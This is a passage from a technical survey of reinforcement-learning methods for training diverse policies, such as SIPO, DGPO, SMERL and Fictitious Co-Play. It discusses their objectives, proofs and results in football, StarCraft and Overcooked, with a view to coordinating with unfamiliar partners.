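where $\eta$ is the size of the adjustment. If the first policy attacks down the left wing and the second starts to do the same, the weight rises until repeating the attack costs more than it earns. Once the second policy has found another attack, the weight falls again and training returns to scoring goals. Reward switching instead turns the task reward fully on or off for each game, and a simple bonus keeps the same weight throughout.

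To set the scale of the threshold $\delta$, Fu and colleagues train two policies without any constraint, measure the distance between them, and multiply it by 1.2 or 1.4. This assumes that the two policies play alike.

They also prove that training converges under smoothness assumptions. If returns are at most 1, the final policy can fall short of the threshold by no more than $1/\lambda_{\max}$. They set $\lambda_{\max}$, the maximum weight, to 10, which allows a shortfall of 0.1, but the football thresholds were all 0.03 or less. The theorem therefore guarantees very little in football, where evidence for the method has to come from experiments.

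### Training together or one after another

The alternative is to train all $M$ policies at once:

$$\max_{\pi_1,\dots,\pi_M}\ \sum_{i=1}^{M}J(\pi_i)\quad\text{subject to}\quad D(\pi_j,\pi_k)\ge\delta\ \text{ for all } j\ne k$$

With $M$ policies, this has $M(M-1)/2$ constraints, while each round of sequential training has at most $M-1$.

The sequential method can make a bad early choice. Suppose policies are points on a line, where 0, 0.5 and 1 each earn a reward of 1 and every other point earns 0. With a distance threshold of 1, joint training picks 0 and 1, for a total reward of 2. Sequential training may pick 0.5 first. Both other solutions are then too close, so the second policy earns nothing.

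Halving the threshold solves this problem, because the solutions at 0 and 1 are both 0.5 away from the middle. Fu and colleagues prove that sequential training with a threshold of $\delta/2$ always earns at least as much total return as joint training with a threshold of $\delta$.

To prove this, we rank each method's policies by return and suppose, for contradiction, that the sequential method's $N$th policy earns less than the joint method's $N$th. Then it earns less than each of the joint method's best $N$ policies. The sequential method would have chosen one of these in round $N$ if its distance constraint had allowed it, so each must lie within $\delta/2$ of one of its earlier policies. There are only $N-1$ earlier policies, so two of the $N$ must lie within $\delta/2$ of the same one. Those two are then less than $\delta$ apart, which joint training does not allow.

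The last step of the proof needs a true distance, for which going through a third point is never shorter than going directly. The Wasserstein distance has this property but the RBF measure doesn't, so the theorem doesn't cover the version of SIPO that uses the RBF measure. The proof also assumes that every round finds the best policy available, which may not happen in real training.

Fu and colleagues compared joint and sequential training in a small landmark task with one agent. Touching any landmark earned a reward of 1, and the distance between two policies was the distance between their final positions. With four landmarks and four policies, joint training found an average of 2.0 landmarks over six seeds, and sequential training found 3.5. With five of each, the averages were 2.2 and 4.5. Joint training converged only when the agents explored very little.

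Four independent runs that each ended at a random landmark would together reach 2.7 of the four landmarks on average, so joint training did worse than chance.

### Football results

The football experiments use three practice scenarios. In 3-versus-1, three attackers face a defender and a goalkeeper. In counter-attack and corner, the method controls all eleven players. They start counter-attack with the ball in an attacking position, and in corner they take a corner kick. The attackers share their rewards, and the opponents are computer-controlled.

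To count strategies, Fu and colleagues recorded which attacker was nearest the ball throughout a winning game. They removed repeats and the moments when the ball was travelling between players, which left the order in which players had the ball. Two policies with the same order counted as one strategy. Each figure below is an average over three repetitions, and a dash means no result.

| Method | 3-versus-1, four policies | Counter-attack, four policies | Corner, four policies | 3-versus-1, ten policies |
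|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIPO with Wasserstein distance | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 5.7 |
| SIPO with RBF kernel | 3.0 | 3.3 | 2.7 | 4.3 |
| Ordinary restarts | 2.7 | 1.7 | 2.0 | – |
| Diversity-inducing policy gradient | 2.7 | 2.3 | 1.7 | 3.7 |
| Joint training on action differences (DvD) | 3.0 | – | – | – |
| Reward switching | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| One policy with a strategy label (SMERL) | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.0 | – |

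In 3-versus-1, the gap between 3.0 and 2.7 is one extra strategy across all three repetitions, so it shows very little. In counter-attack, the gap is four extra strategies for the Wasserstein version and five for the RBF version. With ten policies, the Wasserstein version found more than twice as many strategies as reward switching.

Some of the strategies were familiar from real football. In every repetition of 3-versus-1, SIPO found the one-two, in which a player passes to a teammate and runs past the defender to receive the ball back. The other methods never found it. Fu and colleagues did not test whether any of these teams could play with unfamiliar partners.

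### How much ordinary restarts find

Across-run collapse is much less severe in 3-versus-1 and counter-attack than in Monster-Hunt, where all 20 restarts learned to eat apples. If four passing routes were equally likely in 3-versus-1, four restarts would find 2.7 of them on average, which matches the result. The counter-attack figure of 1.7 is what two routes would give if one were three times as likely as the other.

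However, four restarts are too few to show which strategies never appear. In Fuchs and colleagues' ice hockey game, the 20 restarts found only two ways of scoring, one in nine runs and the other in eleven. Four of those runs would usually have found both, but they would not have revealed that eight other ways of scoring existed.

The missing entry in the football table therefore matters, because without it the large advantage with ten policies has been shown only over other diversity methods. Under the same assumption of four equally likely routes, ten restarts would find 3.8, well below the Wasserstein version's 5.7 but not far below the RBF version's 4.3. The figure for restarts could be higher if there are also rarer routes.

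Restarting training can also produce differences that a diversity objective fails to produce within a single run. When Braun and colleagues used an earlier joint method to train sets of five policies to press a button with a robot arm, all the policies in a set often used the same part of the arm, but that part varied from one seed to the next.

The harm from relying on restarts depends on what they are used for. Teiletche and colleagues warn that a partner population built from restarts is "nearly degenerate" if the runs converge to the same convention. The cooperator then trains with effectively one partner.

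### The measure or the multipliers

Fu and colleagues also changed the Wasserstein version of SIPO one part at a time, training four policies in each case.

| Change | 3-versus-1 | Counter-attack | Corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Compare actions, not states | 2.7 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| Use a reward switch, not multipliers | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Keep the weights fixed | 1.0 | did not converge | did not converge |
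| Train all policies together | 2.7 | out of memory | out of memory |

Comparing actions did little harm with three attackers but much more with eleven, as the idle-footballer argument predicts. A second test supports this. When Fu and colleagues added the players' actions to the states that the RBF version compares, its count fell from 2.7 to 1.0 in the corner scenario but stayed at 3.0 in 3-versus-1.

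Removing the adjustable weights hurt the results more than changing the measure did, though. The version that replaced them with a reward switch found only about one strategy, even though it used the same state distance as SIPO. This comparison may exaggerate the effect of removing the weights, since the switch kept settings chosen for them. But it suggests that reward switching's poor results in football were not only due to its measure.

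The results for diversity-inducing policy gradient support the same conclusion. It also compares states with an RBF kernel, so it accounts for how far apart they are, unlike a pure measure of overlap. Fu and colleagues gave it the same inputs and $\sigma$ as SIPO, but it still found fewer strategies than SIPO in every scenario, possibly because it adds its diversity term with a fixed weight.

### Deciding which differences matter

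A distance between states is useful only if it is large for important differences and small for trivial ones. Fu and colleagues found this when they first tried scoring their football policies by state entropy, which measures how widely the visited states are spread. In one comparison, four training restarts that kept passing to the same player scored 0.0397, higher than the 0.0378 for four SIPO policies with different passing routes. A pass between nearby players hardly changes the positions on the pitch, but shooting from a different place changes them a lot. A state distance has the same weakness, so the final count used passing routes.

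Irrelevant information in the state is less of a problem if the policy can't control it. Adding random noise to the inputs of the Wasserstein version left its count at 3.0, probably because the noise looked the same for old and new policies, so the scoring network could ignore it. Details that a policy can change without affecting the task are more of a problem. Braun and colleagues found that a network trained to tell robot policies apart relied on the angles of joints moving through empty space, so it distinguished policies that had the same effect on the object.

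The same difficulty arises in cooking tasks. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) argues that measures of statistical difference ignore the task reward, so they treat two cooks who follow the same plan but walk different routes as different. Its example concerns measures based on actions and trajectories, but the state distance would also count these cooks as different. A measure computed from cross-play scores avoids this problem because the scores depend on whether the two policies can work together.

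Later work broadly supports comparing the effects of actions rather than the actions themselves, but it does not support using one distance for every task. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* concludes that results depend mainly on how a method defines the distance between individual states, and describes the evidence on diversity and multi-agent tasks as less settled than in other areas. For teams, it adds that methods can compare all agents' states together, which captures coordination but takes a lot of computation in large teams, or compare each agent separately, which can miss how they interact. *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that rewarding a single agent for visiting varied states gave the fastest learning on many grid tasks. It also calls this approach fragile because it needs a good description of the state. When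 the agent saw only images, rewarding randomness was slightly more robust.

SIPO's football version receives the exact positions and velocities of the attackers and the ball. Fu and colleagues also tested camera images with the humanoid robot, where the diversity score was 0.62, compared with 0.71 from the exact state. Football from images would be a harder test, since the network would have to infer the players' positions.

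Action-based measures are still common for comparing teammates rather than whole teams. *Graph-SND* (2026) builds on one such measure, System Neural Diversity. System Neural Diversity is the Wasserstein distance between two teammates' action probabilities given the same observation, averaged over observations and pairs of teammates.

### Averages can hide copies

Even with a good measure of the distance between two policies, averaging it over all pairs can give a misleading score for a whole set. Suppose ten policies lie on a line of length 1. If five are identical copies at one end and the other five are identical copies at the other end, the average distance between pairs is 0.56. If the ten are evenly spaced, the average falls to 0.41, even though the set now contains ten different policies instead of two. *Learning Intractable Multimodal Policies with Reparameterization and Diversity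 Regularization* (2025) reports this problem for the actions of a single policy, where rewarding the average distance led to disappointing performance.

The same thing seems to happen in partner populations for Overcooked. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) measured how much the partners' action probabilities differed. Two methods that reward diversity raised the average difference, but in some kitchens their two most similar partners were more alike than those from other methods. SIPO's constraint guards against this because it applies to each earlier policy separately, so a new policy can't make up for copying one by being very far from another.

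### Time and win rates

Sequential training is slow because each round has to wait for the one before, whereas restarts can all run at the same time if enough computers are available. In Fuchs and colleagues' hockey experiments, ten rounds took 14 hours and 30 rounds took 48 hours on one computer. Later rounds were also less successful, and only three of the last eleven produced a strategy that scored in at least 10 per cent of attempts.

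The effect on win rates depended on the version of SIPO. In counter-attack, policies from ordinary restarts won 50 per cent of games on average, those from the Wasserstein version 41 per cent and those from the RBF version 70 per cent. But some policies were much weaker than average. In one set of four from the Wasserstein version, three won between 44 and 55 per cent of their counter-attacks, and the fourth won only 17 per cent. Fu and colleagues accept such policies deliberately, since SIPO requires each policy to be different but sets no minimum return.

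## Keeping return high while seeking diversity: DGPO and limits on lost return

A minimum return would have kept SIPO's weakest football team out of its set. Several methods impose such a minimum, giving up some possible diversity to get good returns. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the policies are for.

### Three ways to combine return and diversity

Let $J$ be a new policy's return, $D$ its distance from the nearest policy already found, and $J^*$ the best return known. Most objectives that combine them take one of three forms:

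| Form | Objective |
|---|---|
| Bonus | maximise $J+\beta D$ |
| Distance floor | maximise $J$ subject to $D\ge\delta$ |
| Return floor | maximise $D$ subject to $J\ge\alpha J^*$ |

Diversity-inducing policy gradient uses a bonus, and SIPO sets a minimum distance. Reward switching is a fourth form because it applies that minimum to each trajectory. Objectives based on cross-play scores have their own trade-offs.

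Suppose training has already found policy A, and policies B and C are also available.

| Policy | Return | Distance from A | Score with a bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | $10$ |
| B | 9.5 | 1 | $9.5+\beta$ |
| C | 6 | 4 | $6+4\beta$ |

With a bonus, training finds A again if $\beta$ is below 0.5, B if $\beta$ is between 0.5 and about 1.17, and C if it is higher. Requiring a return of at least 90 per cent leads to B and rules out C, however far away C is. Requiring a distance of at least 2 forces the choice of C, which loses 40 per cent of the return.

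A bonus can also fail to select a reasonable compromise, whatever the weight. A fourth policy with return 7.5 at distance 2.5 would score about 10.4 at $\beta=1.17$, while B and C both score about 10.7. At any other weight, it would fall further behind the highest-scoring policy. Yet either a distance floor of 2 or a return floor of 70 per cent would select it.

Zahavy, Schroecker and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Policies with DOMiNO*, saw similar jumps when they trained sets of ten policies for a simulated two-legged walker rewarded for standing up. As they changed the weight on diversity, the results jumped from almost all diversity to almost all return. Changing the return floor instead moved the results gradually, with a lower floor allowing more diversity.

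*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* describes a small cooperative game with two conventions where a fixed bonus also failed. Players could reach one convention only through a single sequence of moves, and training with the usual weight almost always missed that convention. Training with a larger weight sometimes found it but was less stable.

The right weight for a bonus depends on the units of the reward. If a return floor is set as a percentage, doubling every reward doesn't change which strategies pass it, but adding a constant to every return can. In the example, adding 30 points to each return raises A to 40 and C to 36, so C now passes a 90 per cent floor.

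### SMERL: a bonus only for good policies

Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *One Solution is Not All You Need*, introduced a method called SMERL, which trains several strategies in one network. At the start of each episode, the algorithm draws a strategy code $z$ at random and gives it to the policy as an extra input. The code stays fixed for the whole episode. A second network, the discriminator, learns to guess the code from the states the agent visits. The reward at each step is

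$$r_t+c\,\mathbb{1}\big[J(\pi_z)\ge J^*-\varepsilon\big]\,\big(\log q(z\mid s_t)-\log p(z)\big)$$

Here $q(z\mid s_t)$ is the probability the discriminator assigns to the correct code, $p(z)$ is the probability of drawing that code, and $c$ is the weight of the bonus. A strategy earns the bonus for being recognisable only if its return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best. Kumar and colleagues estimated the best return from an ordinary training run and set $\varepsilon$ to 10 per cent of that estimate in their robot experiments.

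In tests of SMERL, each of three simulated robots learned five strategies and then faced an obstacle, a push on a joint or the loss of some motors. The robot tried each strategy once and kept the one that worked best. SMERL's strategies did at least as well as a single ordinary policy or a set of five in all nine combinations of robot and disturbance, though every method failed under most of the largest disturbances.

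Because a policy earns the bonus only when its return is near the best, all the codes may first learn the same solution and then spread out around it. In the landmark task, a policy that changed gradually from going north to going east would at some point reach neither landmark and lose its bonus. This may be why SMERL found so few strategies in football.

### A 90 per cent floor with successor features

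Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering Diverse Nearly Optimal Policies with Successor Features*, train policies one after another under a return floor. They describe each policy by its successor features, which here are the average values of chosen measurements over its long-run behaviour:

$$\psi^{\pi}=\mathbb{E}_{s,a\sim\pi}\big[\phi(s,a)\big]$$

For a walking robot, $\phi$ contains the positions and speeds of its joints. The first policy maximises the task reward alone, and its return sets $J^*$. Each later policy maximises a reward for having successor features that differ from those of the earlier policies, while keeping its return to at least 90 per cent of $J^*$.

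An adjustable multiplier $\lambda$ enforces the floor. The reward at each step is

$$\sigma(\lambda)\,r_t+\big(1-\sigma(\lambda)\big)\,r^{\text{div}}_t$$

where $r^{\text{div}}_t$ is the diversity reward and the function $\sigma$ keeps the weights between 0 and 1. If the policy's return falls below the floor, $\lambda$ rises and the task reward counts for more. Once the policy is back above the floor, $\lambda$ falls. SIPO adjusts its weights in the same way, but to enforce a minimum distance.

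A simulated dog trained only to stand stood on four legs in every run, an example of across-run collapse. With the diversity reward, it learned several ways to stand on three legs. The two-legged walker learned to stand on either leg, to spread its legs and to stamp, and all but one of its standing and walking policies achieved the required minimum return. Zahavy and colleagues judged the diversity by watching videos. Successor features are averages, so they can hide differences between policies, just as players' average positions can hide differences in football.

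DOMiNO, the later method, trains all the policies at once in one network, which takes a code specifying the policy to follow. When the environment was heavily disturbed, the best policy in the set got 1.5 to 2 times the return of an ordinary policy. But finding that policy took ten trial episodes with each policy in the set, and zero-shot coordination allows no trials with a new partner.

### DGPO: a floor on each side

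Diversity-guided policy optimisation, or DGPO (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2022), uses both kinds of floor. It builds on PPO and, like SMERL, has one policy network, a strategy code and a discriminator. It uses separate critics for the task reward and the intrinsic reward.

The intrinsic reward compares the correct code with its closest rival:

$$r^{\text{in}}_t=\min_{z'\ne z}\ \log\frac{q(z\mid s_{t+1})}{q(z\mid s_{t+1})+q(z'\mid s_{t+1})}$$

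DGPO's reward starts at about $\log 0.5$, or −0.69, when the discriminator can't tell the codes apart, and approaches 0 as they become easy to recognise. Suppose four codes have produced only two strategies, with two codes for each. The discriminator then gives a probability of 0.5 to the correct code and 0.5 to the other code with the same strategy. SMERL's bonus would already be 0.69, half its maximum, because the discriminator has ruled out the other two codes. DGPO's reward would still be at its starting value of −0.69.

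Chen and colleagues prove that the average of this reward is a lower bound on the KL divergence between each strategy's state distribution and that of the strategy closest to it. This bound guarantees nothing, because the reward is never positive and KL divergence is never negative. Evidence that the reward works therefore has to come from experiments.

The training objective combines two problems:

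$$\max J\ \text{ subject to }\ J_{\text{Div}}\ge\delta\qquad\text{and}\qquad \max J_{\text{Div}}\ \text{ subject to }\ J\ge R_{\text{target}}$$

$J_{\text{Div}}$ is the expected intrinsic return. A distance floor first pushes the strategies apart, so that each explores its own region. But two strategies may still converge toward the same solution while the intrinsic reward pushes them apart, which makes training unstable. The return floor allows slightly less than the best return, so the strategies can move apart.

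In practice, the algorithm switches each reward on or off:

| | Return below target | Return at or above target |
|---|---|---|
| Strategies too similar | intrinsic reward only | intrinsic reward only, counted twice |
| Strategies different enough | task reward only | task reward plus intrinsic reward |

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this only approximates the two problems, which can't be solved at the same time. They argue the approximation is reasonable because training mostly worked on diversity under the distance floor first and reached the return floor later.

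The target return is 90 per cent of the critic's average prediction for a team trained with MAPPO. If that average is negative, the target is 110 per cent of it instead. Otherwise, if the best return were −10, the target would be −9, which no policy could reach.

As written, both conditions use averages over all the codes. A strategy with high return can therefore make up for one below the target, whereas Zahavy and colleagues' floor applies to each policy. Similarly, distinct strategies can make up for identical ones. If two of four codes produce identical strategies and the other two are perfectly recognisable, the average intrinsic reward at each step is −0.35, which just passes $\log 0.7$, the lowest of the three thresholds Chen and colleagues tried. This set would fail the other two, $\log 0.8$ and $\log 0.9$.

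### Experiments with DGPO

In the main team experiment, three agents must cover three landmarks without colliding. There are six ways to assign the landmarks, but the agents always start from the same positions, and only two solutions are optimal. An easier version has one agent and four landmarks.

Only DGPO and reward switching found all the optimal solutions in both tasks. DGPO was more than 15 times as fast as reward switching in the three-agent task and more than 1.7 times as fast in the easier one. An earlier version of the paper reports about 0.29 million training steps for DGPO in the three-agent task, compared with 4.7 million for reward switching. MAPPO produced the same trajectories for every code, which is within-run collapse. Training doesn't give a network an incentive to use the code it receives unless the reward depends on that code.

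Chen and colleagues then removed parts of DGPO:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| No distance floor | one optimal solution in each task, with small variations between codes |
| Task reward only from sufficiently different data, with no intrinsic reward | no optimal solution in either task |
| Compare each strategy with the whole set, not its nearest rival | two of three strategies in the same poor region in the three-agent task |
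| No return floor | higher return but less diversity |

The last result arises because DGPO adds extra intrinsic reward once the strategies reach the target return. The minimum return therefore allows the strategies to give up some return, although it might be expected to prevent this.

In two small StarCraft battles, DGPO learned three strategies in 1.5 to 2 times the training that MAPPO needed for one. Three separate runs would take more training in total, though they could run at the same time. In one battle, between three soldiers and three enemies, one strategy was to attack directly, and the other two were to keep moving between shots, but in different directions. A viewer might count those two as the same tactic, but a discriminator that receives positions can easily tell them apart. DGPO therefore has the same difficulty as SIPO in identifying which differences matter.

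Chen and colleagues did not test any of these teams in cross-play. Their results show that one network can learn several team strategies, but not that an agent trained with those teams would cooperate better with a partner it had not trained with.

### What a return floor leaves out

A return floor excludes policies that differ only because they are bad, but it can also exclude competent teams that coordinate on a lower payoff. In the stag hunt, two hare hunters earn a combined 2, a quarter of what two stag hunters earn, so a 90 per cent floor excludes them even though hunting hare is an equilibrium. A cooperator trained only with stag hunters would hunt stag even with a partner who always hunts hare, and at $c=-5$ it would lose 5 points each time.

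The floor also depends on which solution sets $J^*$. In Monster-Hunt, agents trained in the ordinary way ate apples and scored about 76 points. A 90 per cent floor based on that score would be about 68, which would admit every better way to cooperate. Tang and colleagues' best pair scored 258, and a floor based on that score would be about 232, which would exclude the apple-eaters.

Braun and colleagues found that the estimate of $J^*$ strongly affects training. Changing it too quickly suppresses diversity, while changing it too slowly prevents efficient learning. They estimate $J^*$ as the highest return that any policy has reached so far, so the floor on return can only rise. A search that started with policies that eat apples would therefore reject them once it found the chase.

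Kumar and colleagues describe the same limit for SMERL. Their theory covers a changed environment only if the best policy there also earned close to the highest return in training. A partner with an unusual convention changes the environment for the other agent, and the best way to work with that partner may have scored poorly in training.

One of their tests shows how a weak strategy can become useful. A running robot had five strategies. With no push on the robot's joint, the third scored −133, the worst of the five, while the best scored −72. Under a push of 500 units, the third scored −284 and the other four scored between −528 and −1,196. The evidence is thin because it comes from a single seed. The third strategy also scored −88 under a light push, so its low score with no push may partly be noise. But a rule removing any strategy that scored more than 10 per cent below the best with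 no push would have removed the one that coped best with the 500-unit push.

The right floor for human partners depends on how people behave. *ConventionPlay* (2026) argues that people don't always choose the option that stands out, and often follow conventions shaped by their circumstances and past interactions. *Symmetry-Breaking Augmentations for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2024) adds that agents trained to avoid conventions fail with partners who use them. Yu and colleagues' tomato kitchen gives firmer evidence, since training with partners that maximised the task reward prepared agents poorly for one that kept using tomatoes. However, that partner was a script, and the gains with real people were smaller.

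A high return floor excludes little of value if the goal is to find one excellent team. But when training an agent to cooperate with real partners, the floor should be no higher than the return of the lowest-scoring convention those partners are likely to use, and the task reward alone isn't enough to determine that level. A lower floor also lets in more incompetent policies, so it needs another check that a policy attempts the task.

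### When diversity costs nothing

Policies that tie for the highest return all meet a return floor, even one set at 100 per cent. The four equal landmarks, the two XOR solutions and the 24 solutions of the four-player permutation game are all ties of this kind. Symmetries guarantee such ties, because relabelling a whole team's strategy, for example by swapping red and blue in Hanabi, leaves its average return unchanged. Diversity among tied policies loses no return only in self-play, and if team members choose independently, they must also all commit to the same solution.

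*Dense and Diverse Goal Coverage in Multi Goal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that discounting, or the way the environment works, can make reaching a variety of goals conflict with maximising return. Suppose two landmarks each give a reward of 1, but one is 5 steps away and the other 20. With $\gamma=0.99$, their discounted rewards are 0.95 and 0.82. The further landmark gives 86 per cent of the return of the nearer one, so going there would not meet a requirement to keep at least 90 per cent of the best return.

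### Competition between teammates

Some methods use diversity only to raise the team's return. Mai, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Constructive Conflict-Driven Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Diversity*, present one called CoDiCon, in which teammates compete for intrinsic reward. Agent $i$ learns from

$$r_{i,t}=r_t+\lambda\,r^{\text{in}}_{i,t}$$

where $r_t$ is the shared team reward. A separate ranking network gives each agent a different intrinsic reward at each step. Training alternates between the agents and this network:

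1. The agents play, and each updates its own policy using its combined reward.
2. The ranking network updates to keep the agents' intrinsic rewards well apart.
3. It updates again in the direction that would have made the agents' own updates raise the team reward.

The final aim is therefore $J$ alone, with no minimum distance between policies or teams.

Mai and colleagues built a maze with four rooms and an agent at the entrance to each. The agents had 17 steps to collect dots, and the lower room had more dots than one agent could collect in that time. A competing method that rewards agents for being distinguishable sent one agent to each room. CoDiCon found the best plan, in which one agent leaves its room to help in the lower one. Because this plan needs two agents in the same room, pushing teammates to differ more would have lowered the team's return.

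CoDiCon also did best in most of six StarCraft battles and in three football scenarios, though MAPPO came close in the easiest football scenario. In every test, the agents played with the teammates they had trained with, and return in this kind of self-play can rise as teammates adapt more closely to each other's habits.

In the maze, such a team could fail with strangers. Suppose the agent from the left-hand room helps in the lower room in one run, and the agent from the right-hand room does in another. Both teams earn the same return. If a team mixed from the two runs contains both helpers, they both go to the lower room and leave two rooms uncollected, and if it contains neither, nobody helps in the lower room.

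## Overcooked partner populations: from random seeds to diversity bonuses

In the tests of DGPO, CoDiCon, SIPO and reward switching, agents played only with teammates from their own training. A set of different policies can also serve as practice partners for a new agent, the cooperator, that has to work with unfamiliar teammates. Many experiments of this kind use Overcooked, the cooking game in which self-play agents did badly with people.

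The kitchen is a small grid. At each step, a cook moves one square, stands still or interacts with whatever is in front of it, for example by picking up an onion. Each cook can hold only one item, and a full pot takes 20 steps to cook. Most later work uses the five layouts that Carroll and colleagues designed.

| Layout | What the cooks have to work out |
|---|---|
| Cramped Room | how to avoid bumping into each other |
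| Asymmetric Advantages | who does which job, since one cook is nearer the onions and the other nearer the serving point |
| Coordination Ring | whether to walk clockwise or anticlockwise |
| Forced Coordination | how to make soup together when only one cook can reach the ingredients and only the other can reach the pots |
| Counter Circuit | whether to carry onions the long way round or pass them over a counter |

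### Building partners, then training with them

Researchers usually start by training a population of $K$ partner policies, which they then freeze. Next, they train the cooperator $\pi_C$ with a randomly chosen partner in each episode to maximise its average return across the population, $\frac1K\sum_k J(\pi_C,\pi_k)$. The cooperator can base each action on everything it has observed so far in the episode. Because the partners are frozen, the cooperator has to do all the adapting. If both sides kept learning, they could settle on a private convention, as in self-play.

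The history matters because nobody tells the cooperator which partner it has. The signalling game that Ni and colleagues describe shows how much memory can help. In each of 16 rounds, the receiver sees a letter and either guesses the sender's number or passes. A correct guess earns 1, a wrong one loses 1 and passing earns 0. The receiver then learns the number.

There are 24 possible codes. If all are equally common among the senders, a receiver without memory would guess correctly one time in four and lose 0.5 per guess on average, so it does best to pass every time and score 0. A receiver with memory can pass when a letter is new and answer correctly when it comes up again. Once it knows three letters, it can work out the fourth, so it passes only three times and scores about 13.

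Training doesn't always find such a policy. As Ni and colleagues enlarged the pool of senders, a single cooperator fell behind a system that chose among several specialised ones. They attribute this to the single cooperator settling on a fixed compromise that works moderately well with everyone. Their system groups partners by how well they score together in cross-play, trains a cooperator for each group, then chooses a cooperator based on what the partner seems to intend.

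### Fictitious Co-Play: seeds and saved copies

The simplest way to build a population uses no diversity objective. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) took this approach in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, with a method called Fictitious Co-Play. They trained 32 agents in self-play that differed only in their random seed. They saved a copy of each agent (a checkpoint) before training, when it earned half its final reward, and at the end, which gave 96 partners without any extra training in the first stage. The seeds were meant to produce different conventions, and the checkpoints different levels of skill. The researchers then trained a cooperator, whose network had a memory, with these partners.

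They tested it first with simulated partners, including a human proxy, a model trained to imitate recorded human play. The table gives the average number of soups per episode across the five kitchens. In two variants, the partners' networks also differed in size and in whether they had memory.

| Test partner | Fictitious Co-Play | Only fully trained partners | Varied networks added | Varied networks, only fully trained partners |
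|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human proxy | 10.6 | 4.7 | 9.9 | 7.0 |
| Varied self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 | 11.1 | 8.6 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 | 8.4 | 3.2 |

Removing the earlier checkpoints cut the score with the human proxy by more than half. The comparisons in the other two rows give the full method an advantage, because a third of the varied self-play agents were untrained and another third were half-trained, much like the partners the full method trained with.

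More seeds helped up to a point. With the human proxy, the cooperator delivered 8.4 soups after training with checkpoints from 4 seeds, 10.2 with 16 seeds, 10.6 with 32 and 10.8 with 128. Training with 32 seeds but no checkpoints gave only 4.7 soups, far fewer than 4 seeds with checkpoints.

Strouse and colleagues then recruited 114 people, who each played 20 one-minute games with agents from all the training methods. Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered significantly more soups on average than teams with any other agent, and removing the earlier checkpoints again lowered the score significantly. In kitchens with two pots, the agent divided its use between them about 55 to 45, close to the human split of 57 to 43. The other agents mostly used one pot. The same habit had left Carroll and colleagues' self-play agents waiting at one pot while people filled the other.

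People also preferred this agent to the others, although its lead over an agent trained with a model of human play was barely significant ($p=0.047$). Strouse and colleagues recorded only five human games per kitchen, and used half the data to build that model and the other half to build the test proxy. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how well an agent trained this way would do with more human games.

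### Trajectory diversity

Different seeds help only if they lead to different solutions. Yu and colleagues used Fictitious Co-Play to build the population that cooked only onion soup. Including checkpoints added agents that were less skilled at cooking onion soup, but none that cooked tomato soup.

Lupu, Hu and Foerster (2021), in *Trajectory Diversity for Zero-Shot Coordination*, add a reward for differing. They merge the two stages and train the population and the cooperator $\pi_C$ together, maximising

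$$J(\pi_C,\pi_C)+\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[J(\pi_C,\pi_k)+J(\pi_k,\pi_k)\big]+\alpha\,\mathrm{JSD}(\pi_1,\dots,\pi_K)$$

The last term is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the policies' trajectories:

$$\mathrm{JSD}=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_k}\Big[\log\frac{P(\tau\mid\pi_k)}{\bar P(\tau)}\Big],\qquad \bar P(\tau)=\frac1K\sum_{j=1}^{K}P(\tau\mid\pi_j)$$

The divergence measures how easily an observer could tell from a whole episode which policy had played it. Suppose two policies never produce the same trajectory. Any trajectory $\tau$ from the first policy then has probability 0 under the second, so $\bar P(\tau)$ is half of $P(\tau\mid\pi_1)$. The ratio inside the logarithm is 2 for every trajectory, so the divergence is $\log 2$, about 0.69, which is the highest possible value for two policies.

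Two cooks can reach this maximum by dividing the work in opposite ways. They can also reach it by following the same plan if one of them always pauses for a step at the start.

In a long episode, the divergence between two policies can come close to its maximum even when the policies overlap. Suppose two cooks each make 100 choices between left and right that don't affect the task. One goes left 60 per cent of the time and the other 40 per cent. A single choice gives a divergence of 0.02, but all 100 together give about 0.64, which is 92 per cent of the maximum.

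Lupu and colleagues warn that nearly identical policies can saturate the objective in this way. They therefore add a discount factor, separate from the one for rewards, that sets how much of the trajectory counts when the algorithm scores each action. A value of 1 gives the measure above. With a value of 0, the algorithm scores each action alone and averages over the episode, so two deterministic policies that differ at one step in 100 score about a hundredth of $\log 2$. This lowers the score for rare differences, but a cook can still score highly by constantly differing in ways that don't matter.

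Their first test was a one-move game in which one player picks a row and the other a column from a ten-by-ten table. Eight of the nine solutions each require a specific row and a specific column. In the ninth, the first column gives the full reward of 1 with either the first or the second row.

The diversity term favours the forgiving solution. In a population of two, the members earn the bonus only if they differ. If they choose two of the strict solutions, the cooperator has no single choice that earns the full reward with both. But if one member picks the first row and the other picks the second, the cooperator can pick the first column and earn 1 with either.

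Lupu and colleagues trained 50 such populations, and the cooperators did as well in cross-play as in self-play. Cooperators trained without the diversity term did only slightly better than chance in cross-play, as did agents trained alone. Diversity within each population therefore made separately trained cooperators agree on a strategy. This requires a game with one solution that suits more partners than the others do, and the four equal landmarks offer no such solution.

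In a longer paper with the same title, Lupu, Cui and colleagues (2021) applied the method to Hanabi, starting from agents trained with Other-Play. Those agents averaged 23.65 in cross-play. A cooperator trained with a pool of them scored about the same, 23.66, but adding the diversity term raised the score to 24.09. The gain is small, but it brought the score within 0.13 of the cooperator's self-play score of 24.22.

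### Maximum entropy population training

Comparing whole trajectories can make gradient estimates very noisy. Zhao, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, compare actions instead. They started from an objective that adds two quantities, the average entropy of the policies and the average KL divergence between pairs of them. But the number of pairs grows with the square of the population, and KL divergence has no upper limit, which can destabilise training. They replaced the objective with a lower bound on it, the entropy of the average policy:

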